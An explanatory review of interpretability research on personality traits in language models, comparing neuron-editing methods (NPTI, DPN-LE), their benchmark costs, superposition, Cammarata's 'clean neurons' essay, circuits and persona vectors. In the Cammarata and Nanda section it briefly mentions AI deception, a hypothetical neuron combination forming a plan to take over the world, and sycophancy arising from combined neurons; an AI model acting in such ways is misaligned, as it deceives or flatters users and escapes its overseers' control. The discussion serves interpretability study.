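Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, got a much weaker effect from NPTI on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with their own method, in which they fine-tuned a model for each end of each trait, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and added the difference back to the original model in varying amounts. They interviewed the models with items from the Big Five Inventory, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Adding the weight differences moved agreeableness between 1.1 and 4.9, while NPTI moved it only between 3.0 and 4.2. The unmodified model already scored 4.24, so NPTI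 could make it less agreeable but not more.

Sun and colleagues also tried to set all five traits at once. The correlation between the requested setting and the resulting score averaged 0.43 for NPTI, between 0.58 and 0.65 for the weight differences, and 0.83 for prompting. NPTI's correlation was about zero for neuroticism, its strongest trait in the original tests. Deng and colleagues had shown a few replies that combined two traits, such as one that was both excited and nervous about approaching an influential stranger, but these are weak evidence that the neuron lists for different traits combine reliably.

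### Where NPTI's neurons lie

Most of the neurons on NPTI's lists are in the deeper layers, those nearer the output. But when Deng and colleagues changed the listed neurons in only one layer, or in five consecutive layers, the middle layers had the strongest influence on the trait, followed by the early ones. Changing the listed neurons in all 32 layers together worked better than changing those in any small group of layers.

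One possible explanation is that the deeper neurons help produce the words the model is about to write. An extraverted reply has more exclamation marks and mentions of friends, so neurons that help produce these will be active more often, whether or not they helped make the reply extraverted. A change in a middle layer can also influence every layer after it.

The location of these neurons is uncertain. Wei and colleagues applied the same 10-point rule to one topic at a time in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-8B and found their highest concentration in the middle layers.

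### DPN-LE, a method with far fewer neurons

Adjusting one trait can mean changing tens of thousands of neurons. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, suspected that many of these neurons have little to do with personality and that changing them damages the model's other abilities. Their method, Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing, looks for a much smaller set to change.

It starts from the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions for a trait. The model reads each question once with a description from the high end of the trait and once with one from the low end. Zheng and colleagues record the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The value they record, $h_i$, is the activation multiplied by the second number in the gated formula, so it is the amount of the row $w_{2,i}$ that the neuron actually adds to the residual stream. For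 each neuron they then compute

$$s_i = \bar{h}_i^{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{low}}, \qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{high}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{low}}^2)/2}}$$

The first quantity, $s$, is the difference between the neuron's average values under the two kinds of description. The second, Cohen's $d$, divides this difference by the typical spread of the values ($\sigma$ here is a standard deviation). A large $d$ means the two sets of values overlap little. A neuron qualifies only if its $d$ is above 0.8 or below −0.8 and the size of its $s$ is in roughly the top 0.5% for its layer.

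Suppose the cutoff for $s$ in some layer is 0.4. The filters would then treat three made-up neurons as follows:

| High average | Low average | Spread | $s$ | $d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Selected |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.25 | Rejected, difference too small |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Rejected, too much overlap |

While the model writes, DPN-LE adds $\gamma s_i$ to each selected neuron to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. A variant, DPN-LE$_w$, multiplies each addition by a weight between 0.75 and 1 that depends on the neuron's $d$.

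This does something different from NPTI's boost. Since $s_i$ is fixed, the change to a layer's output is also fixed:

$$\text{FFN}'(x) = \text{FFN}(x) + \gamma \sum_{i \in S} s_i\, w_{2,i}$$

where $S$ is the set of selected neurons. Whatever the token, the layer adds the same extra vector to the residual stream. NPTI raises the activation before the model multiplies it by the second number, which varies from token to token and can be negative. The same NPTI boost can therefore push the stream one way at one token and the opposite way at the next. DPN-LE uses neurons to build its vector, but its effect is that of steering along a direction in each layer.

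Zheng and colleagues apply the method only to layers 12 to 31, counting from 0. When they projected the neuron values onto the two axes of greatest variation, the high-trait and low-trait prompts formed separate clusters from layer 12 onwards.

The method selects about 711 neurons for the high end of a trait and 713 for the low end. Together they make up about 0.5% of the 286,720 neurons in the 20 layers it edits, which is the share given in its published description, and 0.3% of all 458,752 neurons in the network. For NPTI, Zheng and colleagues count about 21,200 and 22,100 neurons in its two lists. Both methods change both lists whichever way they push the trait, so this method changes about 1,400 neurons in total and NPTI changes about 43,000, or 9.5% of the network.

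### What the edits cost

Zheng and colleagues measured the side effects on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), TriviaQA (factual knowledge), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The unmodified LLaMA-3-8B solved 75.4% of the arithmetic problems and answered 66.4% of the trivia questions with an exact match. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over the five traits, first for the high end of a trait and then for the low end.

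| | NPTI | DPN-LE, strength chosen for each trait | DPN-LE, strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per trait direction | about 21,000 | about 710 | about 710 |
| Trait score | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.02 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| GSM8K | −16.0 / −40.8 | not reported | −10.3 / −5.1 |
| TriviaQA | −5.1 / −6.5 | not reported | −6.2 / −8.2 |
| HotpotQA | +0.5 / −1.5 | not reported | −1.6 / −1.4 |

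The smaller edit does much less damage to arithmetic, especially at the low end of a trait. On TriviaQA, it lost slightly more than NPTI in both directions, while the weighted variant lost slightly less than NPTI, at 4.0 and 5.9 points. The evidence that DPN-LE preserves the model's abilities therefore comes mainly from arithmetic, and even there some losses were large, such as 18.8 points when the researchers made the model neurotic.

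DPN-LE reached its trait score of 9.11 with a separate strength for each end of each trait, from 0.8 to 1.5, but Zheng and colleagues measured its side effects at a strength of 0.8 throughout, where the trait score is only 8.02. That is about half of the possible effect, and less than they got with a single adjective in the prompt (8.69). NPTI's side effects come from a setting that produces a much stronger trait. A fair test would compare side effects at equal trait scores, and some of DPN-LE's advantage might then disappear.

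Raising DPN-LE's strength from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the trait score from 8.59 to 8.85 but lowered fluency from 9.33 to 8.17. At 1.5, fluency dropped sharply to 5.42, and the trait score also fell, to 8.49.

NPTI's arithmetic losses are disputed. Deng and colleagues had run GSM8K on the same model, with results ranging from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 4.1. The average loss was 1.0 point for the high end of a trait and 2.6 for the low end, which would make NPTI less harmful than DPN-LE.

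Part of this gap may be due to Zheng and colleagues using a strength of 1.4 for every trait. Deng and colleagues had tuned openness separately, trying only values from 0.4 to 0.9. Too high a strength could explain why the model lost 66 points when Zheng and colleagues made it less open, but only 4 when Deng and colleagues did. It doesn't explain the results for agreeableness, because the original tuning range for that trait included 1.4. When made less agreeable, the model lost 33.2 points according to Zheng and colleagues and 3.2 according to Deng and colleagues. Differences in how the two groups prompted the model or marked its answers might be responsible. The size of DPN-LE's advantage will remain unknown until someone runs both methods in one setup at matched trait strength.

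Both groups agree that changing personality neurons can harm other abilities. Deng and colleagues saw their largest loss, 7 points on a test of common sense, when they made the model neurotic. They noticed in its replies that it had become anxious and unsure of its explanations, and they thought this led to wrong answers. If so, some of the loss comes from the trait itself, and a neurotic model would make these mistakes however it was produced. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the harm to neurons that serve both personality and general knowledge. Testing a model made equally neurotic by prompting would help to separate the two explanations.

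DPN-LE also gave up some precision. In a test of how closely a model could match the questionnaire answers of 300 real people, its total error was 6.75, compared with 3.50 for NPTI. Unlike DPN-LE, NPTI had the advantage of using those people's scores on a shorter questionnaire to guide its changes.

### Why one trait can have 700 neurons or 21,000

Each count follows from the definition of a trait neuron and the cutoff that the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how many neurons a trait has. The difference between them doesn't mean that one is wrong, or that NPTI's list is DPN-LE's list plus a lot of noise.

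NPTI and DPN-LE can select different neurons. A neuron whose value moves from slightly below zero to slightly above it can have a large $\delta$ and a tiny $s$, so NPTI would select it but DPN-LE would not. NPTI would miss a neuron that stays positive but doubles in value, while DPN-LE could well select it. NPTI also counts activity over whole replies, including activity that reflects the different words in them, whereas DPN-LE measures activity at a single moment, after the model has read the description and the question but before it has chosen any words.

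The cutoffs have an even greater effect on the count. In DPN-LE, the requirement on the size of $s$ excludes far more neurons than the cutoff on Cohen's $d$. In layer 12, an average of 29% of neurons pass the $d$ cutoff, or about 4,100 of 14,336. If the other edited layers are similar, this cutoff alone would select some 83,000 neurons, nearly twice as many as NPTI's two lists together. The size requirement alone leaves about 72 neurons per layer, and adding the $d$ cutoff removes only 1–4% of those.

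DPN-LE finds nearly the same number of neurons for every trait, between 661 and 746 at each end, because its cutoff is always the top 0.5%. NPTI uses a fixed threshold, so its count varies from 10,278 neurons for high conscientiousness to 31,790 for low openness.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the neurons they keep are specific to personality. They describe the lists for the high and low ends as mutually exclusive, which is true by definition because no neuron can have a $d$ both above 0.8 and below −0.8. Neither filter checks what a neuron does during arithmetic or any other task, so a neuron that matters for both personality and arithmetic passes as easily as one that matters only for personality. Zheng and colleagues suggest screening out reasoning neurons as future work.

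They also report that a small set of neurons works better than a large one. With the strength fixed at 1.0, increasing the selection from 0.5% to 3% of each layer raised the trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68, while fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78. But adding neurons at a fixed strength also makes the total push larger, which damages fluency on its own. The experiment therefore shows that the extra neurons aren't needed at this strength, but not that they are less specific to the trait.

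### Do different searches find the same neurons?

Zheng and colleagues compare how many neurons the two methods list, but not which ones. If NPTI's lists cover 9.5% of the network, about 135 of DPN-LE's 1,400 neurons would be on them by chance.

A proper comparison would also have to treat each layer separately. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons when a model worked on different academic subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects shared more than dissimilar ones, and in layer 35 the overlap rose again for all pairs. Two lists that overlap in an early layer may therefore share only neurons that are active for almost any input.

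The list of neurons also depends on the questions. When Wei and colleagues applied the 10-point rule to each of 30 topics separately, they got different neurons for different topics within the same trait.

The most direct test of overlap looked at hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts, rather than personality. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer was false. A penalty during training pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights counted as hallucination neurons. This left between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the set of questions.

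The lists of neurons were unstable. The researchers repeated the search on random resamples of the same data and divided the number of neurons that two lists shared by the number that appeared on at least one of them. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 means identical lists. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top ones. The lists for general trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, while those for biomedical questions and ordinary web queries shared none. Three neurons recurred in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Even three or four shared neurons is far more than chance would produce with such short lists, so the searches were not selecting neurons at random.

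Cavus and colleagues trace the instability to neurons whose activity rises and falls together. Of the 22 neurons they examined, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one and drops the other more or less arbitrarily, and a slightly different dataset can reverse the choice. The classifier works with either neuron. One trained on web queries detected false biomedical answers fairly well (0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), although the two sets of questions had no selected neurons in common.

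NPTI and DPN-LE test each neuron separately, so two near-duplicates would usually both pass or both fail. Their lists of neurons should therefore be more stable than those from a classifier that keeps only one of the two, though neither paper reports repeating its search on resampled questions. If personality neurons also come in correlated groups, a short list could control a trait with a few neurons from each group, while a long list would include most of them. A search with slightly different settings could then pick different neurons from the same groups and work just as well.

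## Does one neuron carry one meaning?

NPTI and DPN-LE select neurons whose activity differs between two characters, without checking what else those neurons do. If a neuron on the extraversion list only detects excitement, for example, a researcher can see why it is there and expect an edit to change little besides excitement. The researcher can infer much less from finding a neuron on the list if it has several unrelated functions.

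The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes what a neuron with one meaning would look like. A neuron for "blue" would have a large positive activation whenever the current token is the word "blue" and stay close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation would also move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The agreeableness neuron that Deng and colleagues plotted meets only part of this standard. The sign of its activation mostly matches the character the model is playing on personality questions, but this doesn't show what the neuron does while the model writes code.

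### Three features in two neurons

Interpretability researchers long believed that most neurons do not carry a single meaning, and the best-known evidence came from image models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an early finding of a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of another image classifier, ResNet50, in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

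The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature here is any property that the network represents, whether or not an autoencoder has found it.) If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1, the network's vector $x$ and the reading $r_j$ that a later layer gets for feature $j$ are

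$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad r_j = x \cdot d_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last sum is the interference from other features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. To fit in three features, say excitement, worry and arithmetic, the network can space them evenly around a circle:

$$d_E = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_W = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_A = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

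Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

| Active features | Vector | Excitement reading | Worry reading | Arithmetic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Excitement and worry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, a nonlinear function that turns negative readings into zero removes the interference completely. When two are active, each appears at half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, about 99% of the tokens with any active feature have only one. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have far more nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference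 between any two features can be much smaller.

If the two numbers in the vector are the values of two neurons, the first neuron is 1 for excitement and −0.5 for both worry and arithmetic, so it responds to all three. A search for excitement neurons would select it and not the second neuron, which is 0 for excitement. But raising the first neuron by 1 while the model is doing arithmetic changes the vector from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0.5, −0.87). The excitement reading rises from −0.5 to 0.5, as intended, but the arithmetic reading falls from 1 to 0.5. If real networks work like this, trait edits will damage other abilities even when researchers choose the neurons well.

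However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. In a two-neuron layer, features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* traces polysemanticity to a network's freedom to represent the same point in different coordinates. A feed-forward layer has less of this freedom because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to align with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

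### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain the neurons of its early language model GPT-2 XL with automated tools. The project could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The result strengthened the case for superposition, and many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders.

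Nick Cammarata started that project and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. On 15 October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argues that he and others had misread the evidence.

His main example is the cat-and-car neuron in an image model called InceptionV1. When he looked at its images again for a single thing they might share, he saw a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes push its value the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a 30 October revision in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

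Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron combined two unrelated things. Superposition would group things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization groups them because they are related, at least within the network.

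Another example appears in *I Can See Everything*, in quotations from the essay by the blogger thezvi. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

Cammarata then returned to GPT-2 XL and, using modern AI tools, estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The rise from 1.7% to 70% doesn't measure progress directly, because 1.7% is the share of neurons that the 2023 tools could explain, while 70% is the share that Cammarata judges to have one main meaning. In 2023, a neuron with a single meaning would have counted as a failure if the tools couldn't name that meaning. thezvi gives a similar warning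 about comparing the 1.7% with the essay's 90% figure for a newer model.

### Poles and main jobs

The newer model is Qwen3-32B, an open model of the same kind as the chatbots in the personality experiments. Cammarata estimates roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

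A pole is most likely one sign, positive or negative, of the value by which a gated layer multiplies a neuron's row. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this sign in its neuron labels, so "L23/N8079−" means neuron 8,079 in layer 23 when its value is negative. The V-shape neuron has a similar pair of opposites, pointed shapes and rounded ones.

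If this reading is right, finding that 90% of poles are clean is a weaker result than finding that 90% of neurons are. A neuron with two unrelated meanings, one at each pole, would count as two clean poles. If the two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would even have two clean poles.

The distinction also matters for editing traits. The same NPTI boost can strengthen a neuron's positive pole on one token and its negative pole on the next, while DPN-LE always pushes a given neuron towards the same pole. If the two poles often have different functions, NPTI is more likely than DPN-LE to cause unintended effects, even if each pole has only one function.

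Cammarata says that neurons tracking a feeling or a social cue are among the most common he has found. This is promising for personality research, but the neuron he gives as an example is very narrow. It tracks feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase outperforms the expensive option. He also expects deception to consist of finer parts, whose details matter for safety and which researchers can discover only by looking inside the network. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network, where explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, than to search directly for a broad concept.

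Extraversion seems at least as broad as deception, so it would have no neuron of its own. A search for extraversion neurons would return many narrow ones, possibly thousands, for things like parties, jokes and exclamation marks. The list would change with the subject of the questions, as Wei and colleagues found when they searched one topic at a time. This would fit both Cammarata's account and superposition, so we can't use the trait experiments to choose between them.

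### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports two of his reasons. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

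The definition is loose. Cammarata would count even a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together, and with enough imagination, one can group almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships, insulin and several other things, then explains that all of them come from Italy. That explanation could be a real insight into such a neuron or a story made up to fit the list.

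Testing predictions can separate the two. If the neuron responds to things made in Italy, it should also respond to Italian products that were not on the list, but not to similar products from elsewhere. The V-shape explanation does quite well here, since it covers the corner of a pool table and excludes the dobermann. Arora and colleagues used descriptions of language-model neurons that were chosen by a more systematic version of this test. Language models wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one, and the description that gave the best predictions was kept. That description can still be poor if the other 19 were worse.

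A label that fits almost every strong activation might still miss other things the neuron does when it activates weakly, and Cammarata's account of neurons as having main jobs also allows for minor ones. Someone who only wants to know a neuron's main job can ignore these, but they matter when changing its value on every token, because the edit also applies where the neuron is doing something else.

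Nanda also worries that even correct labels may give an incomplete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In a less dramatic hypothetical case, one neuron might respond to signs that the user wants approval, and another might respond when the model is about to correct someone. Both labels might be accurate without revealing sycophancy, which could depend on how a later layer combines the two neurons' outputs. Cammarata and Nanda can therefore agree that a network builds deception from smaller parts, but they disagree about how much one learns by naming those parts.

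Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. A technical companion paper was still to come when IBTimes UK covered the essay, and Head Topics, writing after the revision, quotes academics who note that nobody has peer-reviewed the findings. The 90% is one group's estimate, and other researchers can't yet check it by applying the same criterion to the same neurons.

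### How many neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by asking how few neurons a model needs for a task. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layer sizes as the LLaMA-3-8B of the NPTI experiments, made verbs agree with their subjects in number. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used four kinds of sentence, including some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

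To select neurons, they compared each neuron's value in the singular and plural versions of a sentence. They multiplied the difference by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that should be able to do the task alone. To test it, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured $m$, the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one:

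$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

"Nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving the rest intact. If that reduced the preference to 0.2, the same fraction would be 0.05, so little of the ability would remain outside the circuit.

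About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the best results with features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues think neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those studies examined what a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream after mixing its neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many parts. They propose, as described above, that the nonlinear function encourages the network to use single neurons because it acts on each neuron separately. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

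A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying the values in a group by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

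The strongest result came from neuron L23/N8079−, whose description is the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. Changing this neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions about state capitals.

These results show that small sets of neurons can perform a computation, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron in the grammar circuit might also help with other tasks, since the researchers tested it only on grammar. The descriptions also fit the groups imperfectly. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, since the researchers had to keep about 100,000 of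 them to get above 80% faithfulness when they removed connections as well as neurons.

Choosing between "is" and "are" is also a much smaller task than sounding extraverted for several hundred tokens. A circuit for a trait might need many more neurons, or different ones at different points in a reply.

### When a group of neurons changes an answer

In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group changed the answer to "Simba" and left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead, that probability was 0.91.

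Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a real causal experiment but points out that Goodfire's public account does not explain how the researchers chose the number 18 or what removal involved. He ran similar experiments on smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons with the largest effects and set them to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. These results met the usual standards for claiming to have found neurons for capitals.

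Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same values whatever the question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5. The model needed that nearly constant signal, but he found no evidence that it had anything to do with Paris or Stockholm. The signal might mean something as general as "answer with a letter".

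The second study tested three models on two-step riddles like the one about *The Lion King*. He replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, this moved the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, for example from Scar to Simba. Doing the same with random neurons never did. These neurons did depend on content, although values from an unrelated riddle also disrupted the answer considerably. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Without this kind of test, a researcher who found one of the subsets might assume that the model stores the answer only there.

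### Pushing every neuron and asking "Who are you?"

The largest experiment of this kind was done for the Neuron Persona Library, published on the website Neuron Personas. Researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons alone, first up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Since each neuron was pushed twice, these replies came from between 17,110 and 34,220 different neurons.

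The library's introduction omits who did the work, which model they used, and how hard they pushed the neurons. The number of neurons matches Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, but another model could have the same dimensions. The missing push strength is a bigger problem, because pushing a neuron within its normal range gives much better evidence about its usual role than pushing it far outside that range.

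A neuron can change the model's answer about who it is without normally having any role in that answer. The many thousands of neurons that can change it are therefore not necessarily neurons for identity. Suppose a neuron responds to ships and makes nautical words more likely. Without a push, the model's description of itself as an AI scores 4 points above "Captain". If these are the only two options, the model picks the AI description 98% of the time. A push that raises the score of "Captain" by 4.5 points makes it the more likely choice, at 62%. Once the reply begins "I am Captain", the model tends to continue in character, so pushing a neuron that responds to ships can produce a complete sea captain persona.

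A push can also disrupt the model. The library contains 35,074 off-topic replies, slightly more than the number of personas. Some of the personas may also come from disruption, in replies that happened to stay on topic.

If a neuron normally governs identity, its value should change when the model's identity changes for ordinary reasons, such as an instruction to play a sailor. Copying its value from the sailor conversation into an assistant conversation should make the assistant more like a sailor, and copying in its value from another assistant conversation should change nothing. Yavuz's capital neurons failed a test of this kind, even though zeroing them clearly affected the answers. The sailor persona should also show in answers to more than one question, since a persona is a pattern across many replies.

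The sweep can also miss neurons. If the model's identity depends on several neurons together, pushing them one at a time might leave the answer unchanged. In Yavuz's riddles, the whole group of 12 neurons could change the model's preference in 28 cases, but a single neuron from the group was enough in only 8 of them.

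## Are directions, learned features or attention heads better units than neurons?

Researchers can avoid testing neurons one at a time by working with the residual stream, which contains the summed outputs of all earlier neurons and attention heads. They take the stream's average state when the model shows a trait, subtract the average when the model doesn't, and use the difference as a direction for the trait.

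### From two averages to a direction

Suppose $T$ is a set of replies in which the model shows a trait, $N$ is a set of neutral replies, and $h(r)$ is the residual stream at some layer, averaged over the tokens of reply $r$. The difference-of-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{r \in T} h(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{r \in N} h(r)$$

Directions of this kind for character traits are called persona vectors. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Steering at the Source*. It uses five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies per trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used much the same method for 50 behaviours, with activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

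Researchers can then read the trait by projecting the stream onto the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the stream:

$$\text{reading} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

In a simplified example, the stream has only two numbers. Its average is (2, 1) in extraverted replies and (0.5, −1) in neutral ones, so $v$ is (1.5, 2), which has a length of 2.5. The two averages have readings of 2.0 and −0.5. A new reply with the stream at (1, 0.5) has a reading of 1.0, slightly closer to the extraverted average. Adding 0.4 times $v$ moves the stream to (1.6, 1.3) and raises the reading to 2.0, the same as the extraverted average.

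The push also lengthened the stream from 1.1 to 2.1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the two effects of steering, turning the stream towards the direction and changing its length. The extra length can itself be a side effect, because it makes whatever later layers add smaller relative to the stream.

Steering a model towards one trait may also change others. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compared the layout of a model's trait directions with people's impressions of personality. The model's two main axes matched warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists had already identified in how people judge each other. If many traits lie along the same two axes, steering towards one trait also steers towards those near it.

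### Splitting a direction into neurons

The neurons write much of what a direction measures, so a researcher can work back from a reading to them. Let $c_i$ be the number by which neuron $i$ scales its output weights $w_{2,i}$, which in a gated layer is its activation multiplied by the second number in the formula. If $v$ has length 1, the layer adds this much to the reading:

$$\text{FFN}(x) \cdot v = \sum_i c_i\,(w_{2,i} \cdot v)$$

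The dot product $w_{2,i} \cdot v$ is positive if the neuron's output weights point towards the trait, negative if they point away from it, and near zero if they have little to do with it. The same calculation works for attention heads because they also add vectors to the stream. The full reading is the sum over all earlier neurons and heads, plus the token's starting vector. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, uses the output weights in the same way to find the direction that a group of neurons writes together.

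To find the neurons behind the difference between two characters, one replaces $c_i$ with the difference between its averages for the two, which is the $s_i$ of DPN-LE. Here are three made-up neurons:

| Neuron | Difference in value, $s_i$ | Output weights along the direction, $w_{2,i} \cdot v$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
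| Total | | | 0.39 |

Neuron A differs most between the two characters but contributes least, because its output weights mostly point in other directions. Neuron C writes against the direction, so its lower value in extraverted replies makes the stream more extraverted.

Zheng and colleagues call their list of differences a steering vector, but they rank neurons by the size of $s_i$ and ignore the output weights. With a cutoff of 0.4, DPN-LE would keep only neuron A and miss the two neurons that supply 85% of the difference. Editing A would also mostly add something other than extraversion to the residual stream, which is one way a neuron edit could damage unrelated abilities.

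This breakdown counts only what a neuron writes along the direction itself, but a neuron can also affect a trait by changing what later layers do. Any fault in the direction also affects the breakdown. For example, if the extraverted replies in $T$ are longer than the neutral ones, some of the top neurons may have more to do with length than with extraversion.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) used directions to find where a chatbot's default character lies among the many others it can play. The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under each prompt, so each model gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers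 averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the rest.

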